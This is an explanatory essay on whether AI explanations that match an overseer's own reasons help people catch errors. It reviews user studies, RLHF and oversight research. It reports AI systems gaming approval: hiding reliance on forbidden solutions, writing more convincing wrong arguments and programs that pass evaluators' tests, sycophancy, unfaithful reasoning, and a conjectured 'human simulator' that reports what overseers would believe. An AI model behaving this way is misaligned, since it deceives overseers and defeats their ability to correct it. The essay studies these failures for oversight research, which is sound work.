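| Rating job applicants | 218 people, 40% with recruiting experience | Bar charts or none | Little change | Stayed closer to wrong scores | No, only presence |
| Income and profession | 26 people, many expert in machine learning | Feature weights or similar cases | Same accuracy with both | More right answers with similar cases | No, only form |
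| Identifying birds | 136 people, most with some knowledge of birds | Correct or incorrect reasons, as text or pictures | Accepted more corrections with correct reasons | Accepted more mistakes with correct reasons | Not directly, but close to it for experts |
| Pricing cars | 200 lay people | Feature weights or none | No clear change | No clear change | No, only presence |
| Predicting dropout | 283 lay people | No explanation, highlights, text or bar charts | More switching with text and bar charts, mainly among people new to AI | Some groups misled more often by text or bar charts | No, only presence and form |
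| Checking facts | 208 lay people | Two kinds of text or none | No significant change | No significant change | No, only presence and content |
| Judging claims about data | Online participants | Citations, code or no explanation | Rated more accurate with citations | Rated less accurate with citations | No, only presence and form |

The studies' results differ partly because they compared different things. The experiment on incomes and professions compared two explanations with each other and with no AI, while the experiment on job applicants compared an explanation with the AI's score alone. The AI's accuracy also ranged from 50% to 73%, lower than many people would accept in a tool they used every day. If the AI were more accurate, people relying on it more overall would more often improve the final answers, as happened in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

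Similar cases and citations helped people reject wrong answers more than other explanation formats did. Both gave people information beyond the AI's reasons. Similar cases showed where the AI had already failed, and citations let people trace a claim to its source. With feature weights and written reasons, people mostly had to judge the AI's account using what they already knew, and the results ranged from no clear effect to more over-reliance.

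None of the seven experiments directly varied whether the AI's reasons matched the user's own. Some studies came closer, but those by Chen, Feng and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and He and colleagues did not properly compare right and wrong answers, and *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* was too small to answer the question.

A direct test would randomly attach matching or non-matching reasons to both right and wrong answers, then measure whether the type of reason changes how well people tell the two kinds of answer apart. This effect is harder to detect than a change in how often people follow the AI, because it depends on four rates, one for each combination of answer and reason.

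Suppose each participant judges 20 cases, five for each combination of right or wrong answers and matching or non-matching reasons. If people follow about 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the random error in one person's change in discrimination has a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. A study would then need about 130 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of ten points, and about 500 for a change of five points. Both figures assume that familiarity affects everyone equally, so a real study would need more.

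## What happens when explanations are trained to satisfy overseers

Researchers who study familiar explanations usually prepare them in advance and watch how people react. Developers of real systems can train a system's explanations as well as its answers. They have a motive to please the overseer, the person responsible for judging whether an AI's outputs are acceptable, and she will probably prefer reasons she recognises.

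Developers can get explanations that read like an expert's in two ways. They can build a system that bases its decisions on the concepts experts use, or they can let a model write its reasons separately and reward it when people approve of them. Only the first method makes the decision depend on the reasons.

### A diagnosis computed from signs

The melanoma system takes the first approach. It outputs "melanoma" whenever its neural network detects at least two melanoma signs. Chanda and colleagues chose this rule because it best balanced catching melanomas against avoiding false alarms, and because an established checklist used by dermatologists works similarly.

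Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the dermatologists' annotations. The loss has two parts:

L = 1 × (cross-entropy loss) + 10 × (Dice loss)

The cross-entropy loss penalises wrong estimates of which signs are present. The Dice loss penalises looking in the wrong place. It compares the network's saliency map for a sign with the region the dermatologists outlined, using the same kind of overlap score as for two lists of signs:

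Dice loss = 1 − 2 × (overlap of map and outline) / (size of map + size of outline)

Suppose a lesion has grey patterns and the network gives them a probability of 0.8. The network's map covers 40 pixels and the dermatologists' outline covers 60, with 30 in common. For this sign alone, the cross-entropy loss is −ln(0.8) = 0.22. The Dice loss is 1 − 60/100 = 0.4, or 4 after multiplying by its weight of 10, so the total is 4.22. If the network shifts its map so that all 40 pixels fall inside the outline, the total drops to 2.22. Raising the probability to 1 would reduce the loss by only 0.22. Training therefore strongly favours maps that match the regions dermatologists marked.

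The loss makes the reasons familiar. Because of the rule, the decision also depends on them. If the system detected only grey patterns and black dots, for example, it would have output "mole" had it not detected the dots. So a doctor who sees that there are no black dots has found a fault in the decision itself.

### Where the tie can fail

The link between the diagnosis and the stated signs is only as reliable as the network's detection of those signs, and the annotations may have made that detection less reliable. Chanda and colleagues told the annotating dermatologists each lesion's true diagnosis, to keep misdiagnoses out of the data. But a dermatologist who knows that a lesion is a melanoma may label a doubtful patch a grey pattern, and ignore a similar patch on a mole. A network trained on such labels could learn to report grey patterns whenever anything in the image suggests melanoma.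 The diagnosis would still follow from the stated signs, but the signs would partly restate the diagnosis.

"Melanoma simulator" is by definition a circular reason for diagnosing a mole, because a dermatologist can only apply the term to a lesion she already believes isn't a melanoma.

The rule also ties the reasons to the decision only when the output is "melanoma". The system outputs "mole" because it detected fewer than two melanoma signs. It may list a symmetrical pattern as its reason, and the pattern may be there, but the diagnosis would have been the same without it.

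The saliency maps would be more reassuring if the researchers hadn't trained them. The system's maps overlapped more with the regions marked by clinicians in the reader study than the maps of a network trained without annotations did (0.48 against 0.39), but the Dice loss rewarded this kind of overlap. The network may have achieved it by using the right regions, or partly by producing maps that look right, and the overlap score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

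Even so, an engineer knows where to look for these faults. For instance, she could ask dermatologists to annotate the images without knowing the diagnosis and see whether the detected signs change. She has no such starting point with the second approach.

### Rewarding reasons that people approve of

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the outputs include reasons, this process trains the reasons too.

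Rewards from people and the reward model depend only on the text, so a model that uses a forbidden shortcut and writes a respectable derivation earns the same reward as if it had followed the derivation. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested how this affects explanations. They gave a small language model algebra problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, which they told it not to use. To check whether it used them anyway, they replaced them with solutions to unrelated problems.

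Before any optimisation, the model was 18.1 percentage points more accurate when the real solution was included, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the solutions differed by only 1.6 points. The researchers then had the model generate 16 responses to each problem and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that acknowledged the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

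Much of that gain may be genuine, because the advantage from having the solution in the prompt shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. A second task gives stronger evidence that selection can increase hidden reliance. The model had to choose "his" or "her" in sentences about people with various jobs, without relying on stereotypes. Naming the job instead of using a neutral word such as "person" raised the share of stereotypical answers by 7.6 points without selection and by 20.9 points with it, while the share of explanations acknowledging the job's influence rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

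Rewarding the individual steps of an explanation may not solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their rewards, describes models that learned to write sound-looking steps unconnected to the final answer.

### When a match stops being evidence

The earlier example of an AI that is right 80% of the time shows what an overseer can lose. Its reasons matched the user's on 70% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones, so an output with matching reasons had a 90% chance of being correct. Now suppose the developers train the AI until its reasons match on 95% of both, without changing its answers. Out of 100 outputs, 76 are correct with a match and 19 are incorrect with a match:

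chance of being correct after a match = 76 / (76 + 19) = 80%

The likelihood ratio has fallen to 1, so a match carries no information. But an overseer who still assumes the old rates will be 90% confident in each matched output. She will expect about 9 of the 95 matched outputs to be wrong, but 19 are.

Her results may even improve. Suppose there are two possible answers, and she follows every output with matching reasons and rejects the rest. She used to be right 70 times out of 100 and is now right 77 times, entirely because she follows more correct outputs. But she used to reject 14 of the 20 wrong outputs and now rejects only one.

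Under the old rates, at most 70% of outputs could have matched, even if the AI had always been right. She can therefore tell from a match rate of 95% that the rates have changed, but not what they are now.

Training can push the rates in this direction without anyone intending it. Suppose overseers approve 90% of explanations that match their own reasons and 60% of those that don't, and cannot tell whether the answer is right. If each round of training makes an explanation more or less common in proportion to its approval, the odds of a match are multiplied by 90/60, or 1.5, each time. These invented numbers give:

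| Rounds of training | Match rate, correct outputs | Match rate, incorrect outputs | Chance correct after a match | Chance correct after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 90% | 63% |
| 5 | 95% | 76% | 83% | 48% |
| 10 | 99% | 96% | 81% | 43% |

In this version, a mismatch becomes a stronger warning of error as training goes on, but mismatches also become so rare that nearly all errors occur without one.

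In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse a similar process mathematically. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. They show that, to a first approximation, training increases this tendency if responses that affirm the user's belief earn a higher average reward than responses that don't. Bias in the raters' preferences can create this difference in reward. The result is about agreement with a user's belief, not with her reasons, but an overseer who prefers her own reasons could create the same kind of difference.

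### What feedback training did to human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes errors harder for people to spot. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

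The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a reward model that had learned either from people's judgments of arguments for answers or from the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. A pilot study had found that evaluators typically tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers used passing the two simplest tests in the dataset as a stand-in for human approval and rewarded programs that did so.

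People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
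|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. The last column covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so evaluators did not accept more wrong outputs there just because the trained model failed on different ones.

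In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. The scoring may explain part of this, since the researchers counted evaluators who were exactly 50% confident as rejecting the output. But this rule can't explain the increase in accepted errors, because those evaluators never count as accepting one.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so the average increases weren't due to a few gullible people.

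Training appears to have removed signs that could have warned evaluators of wrong answers. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when it was wrong, for example by starting to defend answer A and ending up defending answer B. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs had often failed the first test an evaluator tried. After training, some passed all of the evaluator's tests while failing more of the full set than before.

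These changes resemble the falling likelihood ratio in the calculation. Features that used to accompany wrong outputs became rarer, so their absence reassured people more than it should have. But Wen and colleagues didn't ask evaluators what reasons they themselves would have given, so the experiment shows that the arguments became more convincing, but not whether they also became more familiar.

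In an additional experiment, the researchers rewarded models for being correct. The models were correct more often, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The harm therefore seems to come from rewarding a flawed stand-in for correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Later studies support parts of this account. Ferreira and colleagues found that a reward model can favour explanations that leave out what influenced the answer, though they measured what the explanations disclosed, not whether people were fooled. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that people trusted wrong answers explained in an expert manner almost as much as right ones.

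### The human simulator

A model trained on people's judgments might learn to predict what they will believe instead of reporting what it has worked out. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this with a thought experiment about a vault.

An AI called the SmartVault protects a diamond by operating a building full of equipment. The SmartVault contains a model that predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for them to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the model has to represent the tampering in some form, even though nobody can see it in the video.

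The obvious remedy is to train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developers can only train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases:

- The **direct translator** takes the prediction model's own representation of the situation and converts it into human terms. If the model tracks the diamond by its coordinates, the reporter works out whether those coordinates are inside the vault or in a robber's pack.
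- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple cases, a person who watches the video reaches the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when the video fools people. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is still there. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes.

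The same distinction applies to a system that explains diagnoses. Suppose a mole looks enough like a melanoma to fool any dermatologist, but the network has detected evidence that it is harmless. A direct translator would report that evidence in the nearest medical terms. A human simulator would cite the grey patterns and black dots that a dermatologist would notice. Its explanations would be perfectly expert-congruent, because they would match the overseer's reasons whether the output was right or wrong.

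Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails, however unlikely, so they don't claim that training will produce a human simulator. They suggest it may instead produce an honest reporter, because the prediction model already represents what is happening and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer. But they argue that the training loss alone doesn't determine which reporter results, so good performance in cases that people can check doesn't guarantee honesty in cases they can't.

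### The schoolbook method for 36 + 59

Interpretability research, which examines the computations inside a model, has found a simple case in which a model's human-like explanation doesn't describe its computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises experiments on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes them in full.

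The researchers traced two parallel computations in the model as it added 36 and 59. One estimated the approximate size of the sum, and the other determined its last digit. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the units, carry the 1, then add the tens.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but had to develop its own methods for doing the sums. If so, its explanation is what a human simulator would produce, an account of how a person would do them. Because the suggested cause is imitation of human text rather than reward for approval, the example isn't evidence of what feedback training does. It shows that an explanation can fail to describe the computation even before anyone rewards it for being convincing.

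The model's written reasoning sometimes matches its internal computation. When it calculated the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step it had written, the square root of 64, among its internal computations. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that they found no trace of. When it received a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so it may miss steps that took place.

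### How much carries over to more advanced systems

Some of this applies to AI systems of any size. A reward based only on an explanation's text is the same for a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one with the same words, however capable the model is. The calculation about matching reasons doesn't depend on the model's size either.

The size of the effects is less clear. Wen and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards, on two kinds of task. Their evaluators worked under time limits, and the researchers note that more or less capable evaluators might give different results. Presumably, experts given an hour would catch more errors and a more capable model could write better arguments, but the experiment doesn't show which would matter more.

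A more advanced system may also make fewer errors, so losing the check would matter less. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time and gives reasons the overseer recognises for 95% of its outputs, right or wrong. If she accepts all of those outputs, she will rarely make a mistake. But in 100,000 cases, about 1,900 wrong outputs will come with reasons she recognises, and she can't use the reasons to find them. Her confidence would have to come from the AI's measured accuracy, which is known only for cases where someone has established the right answer.

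The human simulator remains a conjecture. Nobody in these studies observed a system that had worked out the truth, recognised that its overseer would believe something else, and reported the overseer's belief instead. The arithmetic example resembles this, but its answer was correct and anyone could check it.

An overseer might hope to learn more from visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards its answer. This text remains useful but is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through such text as they grow more intelligent, though they base this on imperfect proxies.

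There is still a good case for training models to write clearly for people. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a model trained only to get school mathematics problems right. Its solutions were very different from human ones, and people with limited time found them hard to evaluate. The researchers then trained it together with a smaller model, the verifier, which learned to judge whether solutions were correct. The larger model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it played a "sneaky" role.

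The helpful solutions also became easier for people to judge. The sneaky ones contained increasingly subtle flaws, and people became worse at judging them. Training for legibility can therefore help people check solutions or mislead them, depending on whether it rewards convincing solutions that are right or wrong. In mathematics with known answers, developers can make sure that they reward the right ones. If they have only the overseer's opinion, a convincing wrong answer gets the same reward as a convincing right one.

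Legible reasoning can help even when it doesn't describe how the model found its answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and trains another to translate the solution into a form that is easier to check. This made the solutions more legible without reducing accuracy, but the method still needs testing with human evaluators.

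Here a separate model gives the reasons, as in the second approach, but a valid proof establishes its conclusion however the solver reached it. Similarly, carrying the 1 is a good way to check that 36 + 59 = 95, even though the model added the numbers differently. A doctor's reasons rarely prove a diagnosis, because a harmless mole can have the same signs as a melanoma.

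## Checks that do not depend on an explanation sounding right

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, as a valid proof does. Other checks examine the model behind the explanation or the reader's judgment.

### Making the answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI answers that there is a way through and highlights the path. A person can then trace the path in seconds to see whether it crosses a wall, instead of having to trust the AI's answer or solve the maze herself. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. However, a highlighted path can only confirm that there is a way through. If the path crosses a wall, another path might still work, and if the AI answers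 that there is no way through, no highlighted path could confirm it.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores were enough without explanations. The list illustrates their theory but is not a strong test of it, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, presumably knowing how each experiment had turned out.

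The theory would explain why familiar reasons improve doctors' accuracy so little, since finding the cited signs on a lesion doesn't verify the diagnosis. Fok and Weld also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, although it helps developers find faults in a model.

Few answers come with anything like a highlighted path, but many come with evidence. In the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, people said they used the underlying documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. In pilot sessions, the researchers had asked people whether the claims were true. People mostly read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers had to change the question to get them to consider its verdict.

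Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested how people judge AI answers when they have an explanation but can't see the evidence. They asked 162 people to check 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from conservation articles, and made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had only a second AI's explanation of the answer. The acceptance rates in this table are calculated from the reported averages.

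| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 33 seconds |
| AI's explanation | 98% | 60% | 25 seconds |

Discrimination was about 65 percentage points with the article or the paragraphs and 39 with the explanation. Most of this drop reflects people accepting answers more readily, since d′ was only slightly lower with the explanation than with the article (about 1.8 versus 2.0). People's overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and speed might have chosen the explanations.

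The second AI had instructions to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Its readers had no evidence to check the explanations against. Warren and colleagues gave their participants evidence to check, and written explanations did not significantly increase over-reliance. The two tasks differ in other ways, but together the results suggest that explanations do less harm when readers see the evidence alongside them.

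Cited sources are less useful as a check when people don't open them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources were associated with less over-reliance. But Warren and colleagues report that in earlier work of this kind, people clicked on sources only 22–28% of the time. Some of the benefit may have come from seeing a reputable name, which a bad answer can also cite.

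### Changing the factor that the explanation cites

Developers can change the input to test whether an explanation describes the model. If a model's explanation for rating a review as negative is the word "dreadful", they can delete the word and have the model rate the review again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used such checks and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

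Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers to the same question, so the developers need to run both versions many times. If the model answers "negative" in 90 runs out of 100 with the word and 88 without it, the word made little difference in that review. The model may still have used the word, though. If the review also contains "awful", removing either word alone could leave the rating unchanged even though both influenced the model.

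This test also misses reasons that the explanation leaves out. To find those, researchers can check whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to new cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a score:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If readers correctly predict 70% of the model's answers without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have removed 30% of the prediction errors (0.09 / 0.30).

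One of their cases shows how the two tests differ. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures.

- **Changing the cited factor.** A researcher could replace the four women with one. If the model then chose to swerve, the numbers clearly mattered, and the explanation would pass.
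- **Predicting a new case.** The researchers swapped the men and women. A reader who believed the explanation would expect the car to stay on course again, but the model chose to swerve into the men.

The numbers may well have influenced the model, but so did the sex of the people, which the explanation didn't mention.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly taken from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. Explanations removed 11–37% of prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some self-knowledge that outsiders lack. However, 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The predictors were language models, so the study doesn't show how well people would predict the answers.

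*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people and found that explanations helped them predict a model's behavior too. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions, for instance by replacing "car" with "sports car" in a question about whether a cheetah could outrun one. Explanations also improved a weaker AI judge's predictions by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, mainly because the stronger judge already predicted well without them. The score therefore depends partly on the test cases and the predictor.

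An explanation can also pass the prediction test without describing the computation. If we explain a model's addition by the schoolbook method, we correctly predict that it will answer 95 for 36 plus 59, even if it works out the sum differently. And if a model always diagnoses melanoma from grey patterns, an explanation citing those patterns could pass both tests while the model misdiagnoses every mole that has them. The tests only check whether the explanation fits the model, so someone still has to check whether the model's diagnoses are correct.

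### Asking for the user's judgment first

If familiar reasons discourage people from thinking for themselves, making them decide before they see the AI's answer might help. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested this in *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026). They asked 300 people to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from an AI that was right about 11 of them. Half saw the advice immediately, and the others had to answer first. Within each half, some also saw the three features that best supported the AI's prediction.

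Deciding first made over-reliance worse, multiplying the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 1.6. The odds of accepting advice overall rose by a factor of only 1.2, which was not quite significant. The researchers didn't report agreement with correct advice separately, but these figures suggest that it rose less than agreement with wrong advice, if at all. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance in either half.

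The researchers suggest that people who had already put effort into a decision were more open to advice afterwards. They cite earlier experiments with the opposite result, including one in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had decided first. The effect probably depends on the task and on how much people know. Two-thirds of the participants in the new study felt they had the necessary knowledge, but the stakes were imaginary and few had probably predicted dropout before. A doctor with a firm diagnosis might be harder to sway than they were.

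### Giving reasons for or against the AI's answer

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, chose explanations based on how much each user trusted the AI. Participants answered 30 questions, learned the right answer after each one and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong.

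They had first confirmed that trust affected doctors' use of an AI for diagnosis. When the doctor and the AI disagreed, doctors with high trust switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower levels of trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at higher levels of trust.

In the last experiment, 60 lay people answered science questions with help from a real language model, and half of them received the adapted explanations. These results again cover only questions on which the person and the AI first disagreed:

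| Situation | Error | No explanation | Adapted explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust, AI right | Rejected the right answer | 65% | 44% |
| High trust, AI wrong | Accepted the wrong answer | 56% | 42% |

The sum of the two error rates also fell across all the low-trust and high-trust cases, so people were not just trading one kind of error for the other. In the earlier experiments with a simulated AI, giving the same kind of explanation every time worked less well, and always giving supporting reasons made doctors less accurate.

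Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. In the experiments on supporting reasons, participants who saw an explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate experiment, a ten-second pause with no explanation also reduced errors when trust was high. The method would also be hard to use elsewhere, since few real systems can tell users the right answer after every decision or ask them to rate their trust each time. The researchers tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, but their best estimates correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.5. A developer who wanted more reliance could keep the supporting reasons and drop the opposing ones.

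### The same explanation on different tasks

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, first released in April 2026) compared several kinds of support on two tasks. In each task, students received AI answers to ten difficult questions, and six of the answers were right and four were wrong. One task used written logic questions from a law school admission test. The table gives the results for the 80 participants in the logic task, 20 in each group. A participant "corrected" a wrong answer only if she rejected it and found the right one.

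| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

In this study, people who saw the language model's explanations did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, as calibrated trust requires. They answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, significantly more than any other group and more than the AI's own 60%. The improvement in correcting the AI's errors is less certain, because the paper prints the same test statistic for this measure as for accuracy, probably by mistake.

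On the other task, which used visual puzzles, people shown the language model's explanations followed 84.2% of correct answers but corrected only 16.2% of wrong ones. People shown probabilities corrected more wrong answers (37.5%) and followed slightly fewer correct ones (75.8%), but the differences between the types of support were not significant. Fok and Weld's theory may explain why the two tasks differed. Readers can check a written argument about a written question line by line, but they have to translate a description of shapes back into the picture. This is still a guess, because the two experiments also used different AI models.

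The experts' explanations, the closest thing here to expert-congruent ones, did worse than the language model's. But the students weren't experts in these questions, so an expert's reasons may not have been familiar to them.

### Debate and prover-verifier games

A person who can't think of the objection to an AI's answer might still recognise a good one. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, relies on this. Two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides which has won. For example, one might argue for melanoma because of the black dots, and the other might reply that one kind of harmless mole has them too. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. The method fails if the judge can't follow the decisive objection or rewards the more persuasive debater instead of the honest one.

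Results with human judges have varied. Fok and Weld list among the failures an experiment in which Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for competing answers to questions about long texts. Debate worked better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), where people who couldn't see the text chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote the text, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some verified evidence as well as arguments.

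Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a simpler way of presenting two sides. On questions where an AI was least confident, participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The explanations did not respond to each other as they would in a debate. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Participants tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right, so showing people an alternative doesn't ensure that they consider it.

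The participants were also much less accurate than the AI. Across the full range of questions, the AI answered 69% correctly, compared with 50% for the participants' majority vote. The AI was wrong and the majority right in only 9% of cases, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have corrected less than a third of the AI's errors.

Prover-verifier games, in which a model learns to convince a smaller one, can make solutions easier for people to check, but only where the right answers are known. Ordinary training doesn't seem to do this. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well explanations help a rater judge whether an answer is right. They sorted answers into four groups, based on whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without an explanation. Their score averages the success rates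 with explanations across the four groups, so a rater who accepts every answer scores 50% however accurate the AI is.

More accurate models tended to score lower. Training one model on preferences made errors in its answers to school mathematics problems harder to spot. Among wrong answers that had looked right without an explanation, the share that raters rejected after reading the model's explanation fell from 72% to 60%. Rewriting explanations in a simpler or more professional style didn't reliably help, but adding information from outside the explanation did. In mathematics, the researchers compared each solution with the model's other attempts and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 2 to 8 points.

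These raters were language models. In a small study, 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one.

### Testing familiar explanations directly

For a system that diagnoses skin lesions, a study that varies the answer and the reasons separately could work like this:

1. Choose past cases in which a biopsy has settled the diagnosis. Include cases the AI got wrong, so that the researchers know where the errors are.
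2. Some weeks beforehand, ask each doctor which signs she would cite for melanoma and which for a mole. Leave out this step for a comparison group, in case it changes how doctors use the AI.
3. For each output, prepare one explanation that cites the doctor's own reasons and another that cites reasons she wouldn't have given. Keep them equally long, equally accurate about the lesion and equally easy to check.
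4. Assign the explanations at random, and include some outputs with no explanation.
5. Record whether the doctor follows each output, and report the results separately for right and wrong outputs.

The results might look like these invented ones:

| Reasons | Followed right outputs | Followed wrong outputs | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Unfamiliar | 75% | 35% | 40 points |

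A study that included only right outputs would show a 15-point advantage for the familiar reasons. Including wrong outputs as well shows that these reasons made the doctors ten points worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

Such a study would take about 130 hours of doctors' time, not counting the time to list their reasons. Detecting a ten-point change would require about 130 doctors, each judging 20 cases at three minutes per case. Some of the explanations would also be hard to write, because when a diagnosis is wrong, there may be no familiar reasons for it that are true of the lesion.

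Choosing the study's error rate is another problem. If half the outputs are wrong, doctors may become warier than they would be at work. But if researchers keep the AI's actual error rate of, say, 5%, each doctor has to judge 200 cases to see ten errors. One compromise is to test groups at different error rates and see whether the effect of familiarity changes. Developers would also have to repeat the study after retraining the system, because training can make familiar reasons less informative.

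All of this assumes that someone can establish the right answer. If nobody can, researchers might use the experts' consensus, but any mistake the AI shares with the experts would be marked correct. They could wait for outcomes, which may take years. Or they could give the task to people who know less than the experts and check their answers against the experts', as Khan and colleagues did by hiding the text from their judges. That shows whether a method helps people oversee an AI that knows more than they do, on questions someone else can settle. It can't rule out a system that reports what it knows on those questions and what its overseers would believe on the rest.
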